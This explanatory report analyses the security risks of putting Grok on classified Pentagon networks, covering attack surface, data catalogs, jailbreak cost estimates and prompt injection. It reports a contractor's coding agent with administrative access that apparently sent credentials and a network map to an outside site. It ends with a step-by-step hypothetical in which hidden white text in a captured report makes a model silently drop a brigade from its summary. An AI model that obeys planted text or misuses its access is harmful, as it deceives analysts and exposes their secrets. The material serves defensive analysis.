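# Security and Overreliance Risks of Putting Grok on Classified Pentagon Networks

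## The January 2026 announcement and the argument against it

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a family of AI models that most people know as the chatbot on Musk's social network X. On January 12, 2026, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join the AI tools open to about three million Pentagon staff. He also said that leading AI models would soon run on all of the Pentagon's networks, including the classified ones that carry secret material. He spoke at Starbase, the Texas launch site of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which took over xAI the following month. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, so official documents from 2026 mostly use the newer name.)

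Many critics objected to Grok's output on X, or to Musk himself. In a January op-ed, an editor at Cybernews, a cybersecurity news outlet, raised a narrower objection about security. The editor argued that the deployment would give attackers new ways to manipulate a model, that xAI had few people working on safety, and that military staff might believe the model when it was confidently wrong. Hegseth held that moving slowly on military AI is the greater danger.

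### What Hegseth promised

Hegseth made two separate promises at Starbase, which some coverage merged. He said Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's web portal for commercial AI models, and go live there "later this month." He then said the department would "very soon" have "the world's leading AI models on every unclassified and classified network." According to the Department of War's official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he gave no date for the classified networks and did not say which models would run on them. In the Futurism article *Grok Is Getting Access to Classified Military Networks*, Wilkins reported that Grok would enter classified systems by the end of January, but Hegseth had set that deadline only for the portal. The Pentagon missed the deadline, and Grok reached GenAI.mil on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s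 enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for military contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists three coordinated memoranda dated January 9, then the speech, then a press release. The most relevant memorandum is the Department of War's six-page AI strategy (2026), in which Hegseth set out the orders he summarized in the speech.

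In one of those orders, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Pentagon's data and AI programs, to "make all appropriate data available across federated IT systems for AI exploitation." The order covered the systems that units use to run operations, and he asked for the same treatment of "appropriate" intelligence data. Each military service had 30 days to hand over a catalog of its data. Hegseth said "data hoarding" was "now a national security risk." Anyone who refused a request for data would have to justify the refusal within seven days, and officials who kept refusing risked reassignment, dismissal or a loss of funding.

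How much data this opens up depends on the word "appropriate," which Hegseth did not define in the speech. He was more careful in the memorandum, which says the office may order the release of data to "cleared users with valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines." The order makes a real change by shifting the burden onto whoever wants to withhold data, but it does not give Grok access to every secret. Some commentators thought it did. The Energy Central blog post *It seems Grok will make our warfighting decisions from now on* predicted that Grok would have full access to all information on all the military's networks, but nothing in the speech or the memorandum supports that.

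Defense One (2026), a military news site, reported that this was the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, and that the department had been trying to make its data centrally available over the same period. The January orders added deadlines and penalties, and required catalogs of "system interfaces, data assets, and access mechanisms across all classification levels." Such a catalog would help an intruder find useful data, just as it helps a developer.

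### How a language model works, and where the Pentagon would run one

Grok, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT are large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or word fragment. The predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on enormous quantities of text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests.

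What the model produces in a given case depends on three kinds of material:

- **Training data.** This shapes the weights before any user types a word, and its influence stays in place until the developer trains the model again.
- **Instructions.** These include the user's request and also standing orders from whoever runs the system, which the user usually doesn't see.
- **Retrieved documents.** Software around the model can search a file store, a database or the web, and paste what it finds into the model's input.

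The model receives instructions and retrieved documents as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish its operator's orders from document text that looks like an order. An attacker can exploit this with a prompt injection, which is text placed in the input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. In data poisoning, the attacker plants false material in the training data or in the collection the model searches. The model can also make errors without an attacker, and because it generates likely text, a false answer can sound as fluent and assured as a true one.

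GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a special version of Gemini. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the Pentagon had cleared that version for Impact Level 5 (IL5), its cloud security grade for sensitive but unclassified information, such as personnel records or technical drawings that the law protects from release. The portal arrived by email so abruptly that some staff suspected a cyberattack, and Fortune (2026) reports that they relaxed only when they saw Hegseth's memo and videos about it. In the memo, he told every member of the department to log in at once and said that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day."

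IL5 is a grade for cloud services, whereas SIPRNet and JWICS, the two classified networks that come up most often in this debate, are whole networks with their own terminals and access rules. Harris (2026), in *US Pentagon Approved Grok AI for Military Operations*, gives their full names as the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network and the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System. SIPRNet carries material up to the secret level, while JWICS carries top secret material, much of it from the intelligence agencies. Both are separate from the public internet, so an outsider can't simply connect to a model running there, and that model can't browse the web. In the strategy memorandum, though, Hegseth described GenAI.mil as a project to put models in the hands of staff "at all classification levels," so the portal used for unclassified paperwork was meant as a first step.

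Putting Grok on a classified network would not necessarily let xAI read the data there. When a member of the public asks Grok something, the question travels to servers that xAI controls. But a trained model is a set of files, and the Pentagon, or a cloud company with the right clearances, can copy those files onto servers inside a classified network. The prompts, documents and answers then stay inside that network. Ordinary use also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model does not learn from each conversation. Data would reach xAI only through a channel that somebody opened on purpose or by mistake, for example by giving cleared xAI engineers access to the system, exporting logs to investigate a fault, or agreeing that xAI could train later models on military use.

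It was not publicly known in January whether the Pentagon meant to open any such channel. BGR's *The Pentagon Is Integrating Elon Musk's Grok AI Days After Huge Controversy* noted that the extent of xAI's access to sensitive information was unclear. In February, a Senate letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026) asked whether X or any third party would have access to the Pentagon's prompts, outputs and logs. It also asked how the department would deal with SpaceX, already a defense contractor, now that it owned xAI.

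Traffic in the other direction is much harder to avoid, because someone has to bring the model and each new version into the network. Hegseth's memorandum makes these updates frequent. He wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes that a primary criterion for buying them. Even a maker that never sees classified data would therefore repeatedly supply the software that processes it.

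### The security argument, premise by premise

The Cybernews argument comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every access point, meaning any place where a person, document, program or supplier can send something to an AI system or receive something from it, gives attackers another chance to trick or poison the model. Putting Grok on Pentagon networks adds access points.
2. xAI's safety team is small, so weaknesses in Grok are more likely to survive into use.
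3. Military staff may trust Grok's answers when those answers are confident and wrong.
4. Therefore the deployment is a security risk.

Simple arithmetic shows why the first premise is plausible. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of succeeding at each access point, and the chances are independent. With ten access points, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. With a hundred, it is about 63 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and real access points are neither equal nor independent, because an attacker may be able to exploit one flaw in a model through all of them. A defender of the deployment could reply that if the new access points sit on a closed network where every user has a security clearance, the chance of success at each may be far lower than on the open internet, so their number matters less. But the risk also depends on what an attacker could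 do after getting in, and that looks worse on classified networks, since they hold the material most worth stealing or distorting.

Only the second premise, the small size of xAI's safety team, is specific to Grok, and it became an issue in early 2026 after departures from the company. Gemini and ChatGPT also take in documents that could carry hidden instructions, and they also make confident mistakes, so premises 1 and 3 alone would be a case against putting any language model on these networks. But the second premise isn't enough by itself, because a small safety team matters less if the Pentagon tests the model thoroughly and more if it relies on xAI's word.

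Overreliance, the subject of the third premise, means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants. It is dangerous even when no enemy is involved, since an analyst can do harm by unknowingly copying an invented date into a report. It also makes the first premise more serious. Someone who slips a false claim into Grok's answers gains little if the reader checks every claim against the original document, and a great deal otherwise. The December order to use AI every day somewhat supports the argument because, although daily use teaches people a tool's faults, it also leads them to stop looking for them.

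The argument concludes only that putting Grok on a classified network is a security risk. That is true of almost any new software, and Hegseth did not deny it of Grok. To count against the decision, the argument must support a stronger claim, such as that the risk outweighs the benefit, that it is larger with Grok than with the alternatives, or that the Pentagon should have taken particular steps before going ahead. Each of these claims needs evidence about how likely the failures are and how much harm they would do, which the three premises alone don't provide.

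### What other critics argued

Most of the January commentary had other concerns, and it lends the Cybernews argument less support than its volume suggests.

The article in Futurism comes closest. Wilkins recalled that in December Grok had given out the home addresses and phone numbers of ordinary people when other models refused. He also described a survey by the site in which Grok was the only chatbot tested that gave operational suggestions for a hypothetical invasion of Greenland. These are signs of weak guardrails, the training, instructions and filters that should stop a model from producing harmful output. They fit the second premise loosely, since one might expect weak guardrails from a company that spends little on safety, but Wilkins did not discuss the size of xAI's team, poisoning or overreliance. The Greenland test shows only that Grok does too much of what its user asks, not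 that it obeys a stranger's hidden text, though the two faults may well go together. A military planner might also want a model that answers the Greenland question. Wilkins objected mainly on moral grounds, because he thought Grok suited a department that was already using force unlawfully.

John Naughton, who writes on technology for *The Observer*, does not directly support any of the three premises. In *Guess who the US military just recruited?*, he asked whether Grok would have free access to the department's archives, including classified ones, and answered yes. That bears on the question of access, but it goes further than Hegseth's orders did. He was writing mainly about private AI companies' drift into the military-industrial complex, and he was puzzled by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because it had always presented itself as the careful one.

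Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, raised a security concern in late February, after the announcement. Its statement, *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, cited press reports that officials at another agency had found Grok overly compliant and susceptible to manipulation. Without that susceptibility, the first premise would be only a general worry about software. By then the group had sent the White House budget office three letters asking it to bar Grok from federal use, the latest signed by more than 30 organizations.

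On September 7, a week after Grok reached the portal, Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* made a related security argument against the whole GenAI.mil program, which by then had passed 1.7 million users. The op-ed treats ChatGPT and Grok together, consistent with the point that most of the reasoning applies to every model on the portal.

News coverage in January focused mainly on a different concern, Grok's production of sexualized images of real people without their consent. This was the outcry in the headline of the Associated Press story *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026), which public radio outlets including WYSU and NPR carried. The story also reported that Grok had posted antisemitic comments praising Hitler in July 2025. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about either episode.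 Pakman, in the political newsletter *Elon Musk's AI technology will now be used in the Pentagon*, also worried that Musk was gathering too much power.

Hegseth helped keep the discussion on politics by promising that the department's AI "will not be woke" and saying that it would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars." Fortune reports that the second remark later turned out to be aimed at Anthropic.

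These objections are separate from the security argument. A forged document could mislead Grok even if it had never produced a sexualized image and its owner had no politics, and making Grok immune to forged documents would not satisfy people who object to Musk's influence over the military. The image scandal has some bearing on the second premise, because it suggests that xAI released a product without adequate guardrails or was slow to repair them. But it concerns the company's care with a consumer product, and is only weak evidence of whether a foreign intelligence service could plant a false report where Grok would find it.

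### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth argued at Starbase that rivals can read American research papers and copy American models, but they lack America's open research culture, its capital markets, and the operational data its forces have gathered in two decades of fighting. These advantages help only if the people who do the work can use them. The Pentagon's approval cycles take months or years, and commercial models improve so quickly that a model could be well out of date by the time it is approved. In his view, waiting is also risky, because it could leave the United States less prepared than a rival without anyone noticing until a war.

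Emil Michael, the under secretary whom Hegseth made the department's single chief technology officer, made a similar argument. He believed the department had long used too little AI and now needed to bring it quickly to the whole workforce, according to Annett and Giordano's (2026) essay for the National Defense University, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Michael promises that the department will match the pace of the AI industry.

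In the memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that the dangers of "not moving fast enough" are greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means the degree to which a model does what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth concedes a good deal to the critics by granting that the models will sometimes misbehave. The Cybernews argument does not settle whether delay or misalignment is the larger risk. But Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk in the memorandum or the speech, so his claim rests on the analogy with an arms race and on how much weight one gives it.

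The memorandum contains material for a reply to each premise. On access points, it limits data to cleared users with a valid purpose. On the supplier's weaknesses, Hegseth wanted several companies to compete, and systems built so that the department could replace one component, including a model, at commercial speed. The Pentagon could then drop Grok if it performed badly, and frequent updates would bring fixes as well as new capabilities. On confident errors, he ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, and at Starbase he said models would have to be "factually accurate."

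The military's dependence on one AI supplier, which Hegseth did not mention at Starbase, strengthens his case. According to Lawfare, Claude was still the only model the department had approved for classified work in February, although the department had just negotiated a deal for Grok. Depending on a single supplier while quarreling with it over terms of use is itself a security problem.

Using several suppliers and replaceable parts addresses the worry about xAI well, provided that somebody notices when Grok has become the weak part. The objectivity benchmarks address the third premise less well. In the memorandum they appear in a passage against "ideological 'tuning'," and staff may not catch the errors that even a very accurate model makes.

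The greatest difficulty is that Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes the checks that would make up for a small safety team at the supplier. One is test and evaluation, the Pentagon's process for checking that a system works and is safe for its task. Another is authorizations to operate, the formal decisions that a system is secure enough to connect to a network. Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. That includes much of the detail of how the Pentagon tests and authorizes software, which is set by the department's own policy. The second premise would lose most of its force if the Pentagon tested Grok rigorously, but it would become somewhat stronger if the board waived the tests.

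Hegseth's memorandum also requires the program's managers to report deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, and makes usage and impact the main basis for future funding. Its public text doesn't require any measure of security failures. Managers therefore have an incentive to get many people using the tool soon, but no comparable incentive to look for poisoned documents.

Hegseth's answer to this sort of worry was that people learn from failure. He said the old department never accepted failure and so never learned, and he held up SpaceX as the model, quoting Musk's rule to "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones and accelerate like hell." The comparison is fair for many military uses of AI. If Grok drafts a bad supply schedule, someone will probably notice when the trucks don't arrive, and the next version can be better. The comparison fits the security argument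 less well. A rocket explosion is obvious immediately, but an analyst may never find out that a planted report has skewed a summary, and a leaked secret can't be recalled. Exercises can reveal some hidden faults before an enemy uses them. Hegseth promised quarterly combat labs and experiments with AI in cyber defense, but he did not say whether anyone in them would try to fool Grok.

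## Attack surface: what each added access point exposes

The first premise of the Cybernews argument is about the attack surface. *Attack surface*, a glossary entry by the US standards agency NIST, gives the usual definition: the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out. These access points include a login page even if nobody has ever broken through it.

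NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* separates vulnerability, likelihood, impact and risk, which are easy to confuse with the attack surface. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Likelihood is the chance that someone attacks and does harm, which depends on the attacker's intent, capability and choice of target. Impact is the size of the harm, and risk combines likelihood with impact. Grok's document upload button is part of the attack surface, while the model's tendency to mistake text in the document for an order is a vulnerability. The impact of an attack is small if Grok is summarizing a travel policy and could be very large if it is summarizing a list of targets.

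Each of these can change while the surface stays the same. Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the military's cyber defense chief, said AI had caused a "tenfold" rise in vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's networks. Some of those systems had gone nearly 30 years without a major upgrade, so presumably many of the weaknesses were old and AI made them easier to find. Defense One (2026) reports that in May Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wanted the government to patch its software before adversaries got tools like Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and fix flaws without human oversight.

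In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2007) weight each access point by the damage an attacker could do through it divided by the effort needed to gain access. They then add up the weights, because they consider a simple count of access points misleading. A program that runs with an administrator's powers therefore counts for more than one that runs with a clerk's. They also include stored files, because an attacker can write to a file that the system reads later. They tested the method on mail and file-transfer servers, so their numbers don't carry over to a chatbot, but the reasoning does. They point out that a large surface lets attackers exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist with less effort or to greater effect, but doesn't mean that the system has many vulnerabilities.

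### The access points a chatbot adds

A chatbot connected to an organization's files adds at least seven kinds of access point. Isolating the network changes who can reach each one.

- User accounts let people question the model and read its answers. On an isolated network, only cleared staff and contractors can use one, or an intruder who has already got to a terminal.
- Uploaded files bring in text that the user may not have written. Only someone with an account can upload a file, but its author could be anyone, including a foreign official whose intercepted letter an analyst wants summarized.
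- Search over internal documents puts files in front of the model that the user didn't choose. Anyone who can add a file to the collection can try to influence the answers. Data can also leak the other way, since a search tool that ignores permissions could show an officer the name of an informant from a file he has no right to open.
- Connected tools and agents let the model act. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by operating other software.) Whoever can get text in front of the agent can try to steer it, and so can whoever controls a program it uses. Google's agents were to start on the Pentagon's unclassified networks and reach "classified and top secret" later, Michael said in Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026).
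- Stored chats record what staff asked, which can reveal what they are planning. The account holder and the administrators can read them, and so can anyone who breaks into the storage.
- Administrators can change the model's standing instructions, its permissions and its logs. On a classified network they are a small number of cleared people, possibly including the supplier's engineers. On sensitive systems just below the classified level, Microsoft has had "digital escorts" oversee the engineers who do the work. ProPublica found it hard to know whether any of those engineers had ever carried out an attack.
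- The supplier's updates replace the model itself. Someone inside xAI, or someone who has broken into xAI, could tamper with an update and never touch the Pentagon's network, because Pentagon staff would carry the update in.

By the Carnegie Mellon measure, the last two deserve more attention than a simple count would give them. Each ordinary account gives an attacker little power, even if there are a million of them, but a corrupted update affects every user at once.

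A model's placement also limits the damage. When Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, it appeared only in tightly controlled places on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Grok would have a much smaller attack surface in a similar position than as an agent running across many systems.

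### What the arithmetic shows

If an attacker again has an independent 1 percent chance of succeeding at each access point, this time per year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one compromise in a year is about 9.6 percent with ten access points and about 39.5 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) with fifty. The first premise is most persuasive here because each added access point raises the risk only slightly (the fifty-first adds 0.6 percentage points), but together they make a compromise fairly likely.

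The result depends heavily on the access points being independent, and in real networks they aren't. If they all sit behind one barrier, for example, an attacker might have a 5 percent chance a year of getting past it and then a 20 percent chance of breaching each access point. Each access point still carries a 1 percent yearly risk, because 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. But the yearly chance that at least one is breached is now 0.05 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 4.5 percent, with ten access points and about 5 percent with fifty. Going from ten to fifty adds little risk because the attacker must get past the barrier first. A classified network is more like this than like fifty separate access points on the open internet.

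A shared flaw could expose every access point at once. Suppose a weakness in the model means that in any given year either all access points are compromised or none are. The yearly chance of a compromise is then 1 percent whether there are ten access points or fifty, but with fifty, the attacker gets into all fifty. If each had the same 1 percent chance independently, the average would still be half an access point a year, but losing all fifty in one year would be practically impossible. NIST's guide warns that when several risks materialize together, the overall harm may exceed the worst single case. Prompt injection could be a flaw of this kind, since the weakness lies in how the model handles text, not in how the text reaches it.

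Some access points are also riskier than others. If nine carry a yearly risk of 0.1 percent each and the tenth carries 20 percent, the combined risk is about 20.7 percent. Closing the nine lower-risk ones would reduce it only to 20 percent, while closing the tenth would reduce it to below 1 percent. Attackers can also use one breach to open other access points, for example by stealing an administrator's password.

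### Whether every addition widens the surface

Each added access point enlarges the attack surface by definition, but the size of the increase varies. When Grok reached GenAI.mil in August, the portal already had Gemini and well over a million users, so Grok created few new opportunities to steal a login. It did add another supplier, with its own updates, and another model to read the same files. Lopez notes that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion." If a user gives a forged document to all three models, the forger has three chances to fool one of them, although disagreement between their answers might also expose the forgery.

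A new tool can shrink the attack surface if it replaces a more dangerous one. Staff with no approved AI tool may paste their work into a consumer chatbot, which sends the text to a company's servers. Fortune (2026) describes an alternative that government suppliers offer, in which sensitive documents stay in a walled-off library and the commercial model processes only what a search retrieves. This is clearly safer for staff who would otherwise use a personal account.

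The argument depends on how many people switch from consumer chatbots and how many are new to AI. Suppose 100 people in an office of 1,000 were using consumer chatbots, and an approved tool wins over 80 of them but also attracts 700 who had used no AI. The office has closed 80 risky access points and opened 780 safer ones, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much safer they are. Hegseth wanted everybody to use the tools daily, which makes the number of new users large. The argument is also weaker for classified networks. A person at a SIPRNet terminal can't open a consumer chatbot there, so Grok on that network would mostly add new AI use.

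### The isolation objection

Isolation is the best answer to the first premise, because most attackers can't reach a classified network. NIST's guide gives the example of a stand-alone system, whose lack of outside connections makes network attacks less likely. Isolation also stops data from leaving over the internet, so a model can't carry out a hidden instruction to send a file to a public website.

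Insiders are still a danger. Chelsea Manning had a clearance and a valid account when she copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet in 2010. A model that could search the same files would let such a person find the interesting ones much faster. Careless insiders may do more harm than malicious ones. Michael Aaron Cody, who later wrote the Foreign Policy In Focus op-ed, argued in Small Wars Journal's *Corporate AI as the Military’s Weakest Link* (2026) that reused passwords, misconfigured cloud services and accounts with too many privileges have done more damage than any exotic technique. He thinks generative AI amplifies these weaknesses more than it creates new ones, which seems right for most of the access points above.

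Files also cross the air gap. In 2008 malicious software on a flash drive spread to the Pentagon's classified systems. With a language model, plain text can be enough for an attack. Intelligence agencies can't simply refuse text from outside, because their classified networks exist partly to hold what adversaries write, such as intercepted messages, captured papers and foreign news. Isolation protects secrecy better than accuracy, because an attacker needs a way in and a way out to steal secrets, but only a way in to mislead an analyst.

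The supplier is a third route for attackers because Hegseth's memorandum orders frequent updates. These updates no longer come from a single company. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven, including SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks, according to the German broadcaster DW. NIST's guide describes how attackers facing a strong defense move to a weaker target, and a young AI company may be easier to break into than JWICS. The memorandum also orders faster "cross-domain data access," which normally means moving data between networks of different classification, and each such connection makes a network slightly less isolated.

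### The order to catalog data

Even on an isolated network, an intruder who got in would find, among other things, the catalogs that Hegseth ordered for data at every classification level. A data catalog lists what data exists, where it is and which interface a program must use to get it, but doesn't contain the data itself. The catalogs are federated, so each organization maintains its own and the Chief Digital and AI Office can draw on all of them.

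Hegseth said in his speech that the order was needed because too much data was stranded in separate programs and "invisible to operators, engineers and industry," according to Air University's official account. An analyst who doesn't know that another service has already photographed a port can't ask for the pictures. Not knowing what data exists also hinders intruders, and a stolen catalog would spare them much of the slow network exploration that might give them away. The Stack's *Pentagon to plug Grok into classified networks* reported the order alongside the plan for Grok, but the two are separate. Grok can access a catalog, or the data behind it, only if somebody connects Grok to it.

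In May 2021, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, issued the "data decrees" that Hegseth was now enforcing. GovCon Wire's *Kathleen Hicks Unveils Plans to Make DOD a Data-Centric Organization* lists their requirements, including a data catalog and maximum sharing, but also secure authentication, encryption, monitoring and access management. Following the decrees in full should therefore make data both easier to find and better protected. But Hegseth set deadlines only for delivering catalogs and justifying refusals, not for the protections, so an official with 30 days to comply will probably prioritize the catalog over the protections.

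More people and programs will be able to request any given file, including the contractors who connect the systems. In July, Accenture Federal Services won a task order worth up to $821 million over five years for integration work on the War Data Platform, which is meant to supply standardized data to AI agents (Edwards, 2026, *Accenture Federal Services Wins $821M CDAO Task Order for War Data Platform*). In R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, a commentator named Dalton raises a broader objection, that the office's power to release data, together with contracts that allow "any lawful use," effectively ends data ownership within the department. That seems to misread the memorandum. Hegseth used "any lawful use" in a passage about AI companies' limits on military use, so it governs what the department may do with a model, not what a company may do with the department's data.

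### The Accenture contractor's agent

In late October 2026, WIRED reported that a contractor working for Accenture had added an unapproved access point to a Pentagon network by connecting a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the account of WIRED's unnamed sources. The agent ran for two months. The contractor had given it a login so that it could write code and start cloud servers, and that login gave it administrative access and a way around the normal login controls. The agent also needed the internet for its work, and while using it appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. NIST had flagged that site as high risk because a flaw there could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing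 credentials.

The network was NIPRNet, which carries unclassified information and connects to the internet behind heavy security. According to Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026), the system on it served several intelligence agencies and held controlled unclassified information, a category that can include material on nuclear submarine propulsion.

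Accenture says that a thorough and independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. It did not say who investigated, and when pressed it did not dispute that something one could call an incident had taken place. WIRED's sources say that the company at first didn't report the matter to the government, although contractors must report a cybersecurity incident within 72 hours. The Pentagon declined to comment, and nobody has shown that anyone misused the credentials. (A different Accenture case that month involved no AI agent. The FBI removed a contractor who had failed to install an available security fix, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*.)

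If the sources are right, the case supports the view that the privileges each account has matter more than the number of accounts. One agent with an administrator's login exposed more than thousands of ordinary chat accounts could have. The case also shows that an unapproved connection can last for two months on a heavily defended network. It is not evidence about Grok's weaknesses, because the model was Claude, which Pentagon staff were barred from using when the story appeared, and the Pentagon had not deployed the agent. On SIPRNet, the agent couldn't have reached the website at all.

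The contractor's use of a personal account in 2026, after GenAI.mil had opened, is some evidence against the hope that approved tools will displace unapproved ones. The Pentagon built the portal for contractors as well as its own staff, according to Breaking Defense. But a chat portal is a poor substitute for an agent that writes and deploys code, so a supporter of the Pentagon's program could conclude that it should offer approved coding agents sooner.

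The incident also suggests how an attacker could get around network isolation. In *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of the WIRED story, experts explain that developers test some tools and code on NIPRNet before moving them to the isolated networks for secret and top secret work. An attacker with stolen credentials could plant a backdoor in the code and wait for the Pentagon to move it to those networks. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, adds that the government's automated code checks look for mistakes and may not recognize a deliberate backdoor. There is no evidence that such an attack happened.

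### When unclassified facts add up to a secret

Williams also warned that even without a break-in, someone can combine unclassified facts to reveal something classified. His example is a list of places that store hazardous materials and a separate account of weak points in the storage buildings. Each might be unclassified, but a saboteur could use the two together to choose a target.

This problem is older than AI, but assembling the facts used to take time and some idea of what to look for. A model with search over internal documents does it in seconds for anyone who asks a broad enough question. Suppose a ship's sailing date is secret, but a fuel order, a canceled dental clinic and a change to the mail address each sit in an unclassified folder. Even without an attack, a sailor who asks Grok to summarize the week's changes for the crew may get a paragraph that lets any reader work out the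 date, and may not notice that it does.

Reviewers can't easily prevent this, because they label documents one at a time. A folder of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 possible pairs, and far more groups of three. Permissions don't prevent it either, because the user is authorized to open each file.

In its September op-ed, Foreign Policy In Focus cites Pentagon officials who said that a model could combine unclassified information from its training data and unintentionally produce something classified. For Grok, search is probably the more pressing risk, because a search can draw on files from the same day, while ordinary use doesn't train the model. On GenAI.mil, the result would be secret material on a system approved only for unclassified work, with a copy in the stored chat. On a classified network, a model can combine several secret reports into an answer that belongs at top secret or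 reveals a program the reader has no clearance for. Hegseth's data order makes this more likely, because opening up separate stores of data gives a model more facts to combine.

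## Prompt injection: tricking a model through what it reads

Classified networks hold text written by adversaries. That text is harmless in most software because the software doesn't act on it. A word processor, for example, only displays a sentence. A language model may act on what it reads, so prompt injection is the most direct support for the first premise.

### Why a model follows text it should only read

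When an analyst asks Grok to summarize a report, Grok receives the operator's standing instructions, the analyst's request and the report as a single sequence of word fragments. Any fragment, including one from page 40 of the report, can influence what Grok writes next.

Developers use software that labels where the instructions end and the document begins, and they train the model to give the operator's instructions priority. But the labels are part of the same sequence of text as the document, and training only makes the model very likely to respect them. An attacker can imitate the labels, or write something that looks enough like a legitimate order that the model follows it despite its training.

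Databases had a similar flaw, which let attackers run commands by typing them into web forms. Programmers largely fixed it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Today's language models have no separate channel for data. Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would not help either, because users often want it to follow some of them. A clerk might, for example, ask it to complete a form according to the notes on the form.

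The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, wrote that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific forms of it. His claim may apply only to current designs. In late 2025, Defense News reported warnings from current and former military officers that adversaries were likely to exploit prompt injection. Liav Caspi, a veteran of Israel's military cyberwarfare unit, compared a hijacked chatbot to "having a spy in your ranks." Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected adversaries to put significant time and resources into exploiting it. In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have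 solved browser-based prompt injection*. Because OpenAI sells the affected product, its admission is stronger evidence than a critic's warning.

Army Reserve Captain Scott Pleasants argued in *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that any AI system is exposed if an adversary can influence its inputs, and that defense organizations rarely use the protections that exist. He was writing about many kinds of manipulated inputs, such as sensor readings, and gave no figures for how often organizations use the protections.

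### Jailbreaks are a different attack

In a jailbreak, the user persuades the model to break its own rules, for example to explain how to make a weapon. In the kind of prompt injection that matters here, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads. The user does nothing wrong and "sees an ordinary response" (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

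Grok has a poor record on jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Grok 4.5 was the weakest of four models, with an estimated cost of $58 for an attack that worked in every field tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro could also be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, with an estimated cost above $14,000. Jailbreaks matter less on a classified network, where every user has a clearance and the administrators can keep logs, but a disloyal insider could use one to get help with hacking.

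xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports that the model FAR.AI tested complied with only 0.73 percent of forbidden requests under attack. This figure and FAR.AI's result can both be correct, because xAI averaged over a collection of attacks, while FAR.AI searched for the ones that worked best. A foreign intelligence service would also search for the best attacks, so xAI's figure could understate the risk from one.

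### A captured document

Suppose American forces capture a 60-page logistics report from a foreign army and load it onto a classified network. Its author expected that the Americans might read it with AI, and added a paragraph in white letters on the white page. The attack would then run as follows:

1. An analyst uploads the report and asks Grok for a one-page summary. The pages look normal, and a virus scanner finds no malicious code because there is only text.
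2. The software extracts the words and drops the formatting, so the white paragraph now looks like any other.
3. The paragraph tells any AI system that reads the report to leave out the movement of one brigade and to describe everything else as routine. The model wrongly treats this as part of its task.
4. Grok produces a fluent summary in which every statement matches the report, but the brigade is missing.
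5. The analyst sends the summary on, and another officer merges it with twenty others into a briefing.

The attack can fail at the third step if the model ignores the paragraph or, better, flags it for the analyst. It also fails if the analyst reads the whole report, but people ask for summaries so they don't have to read the original.

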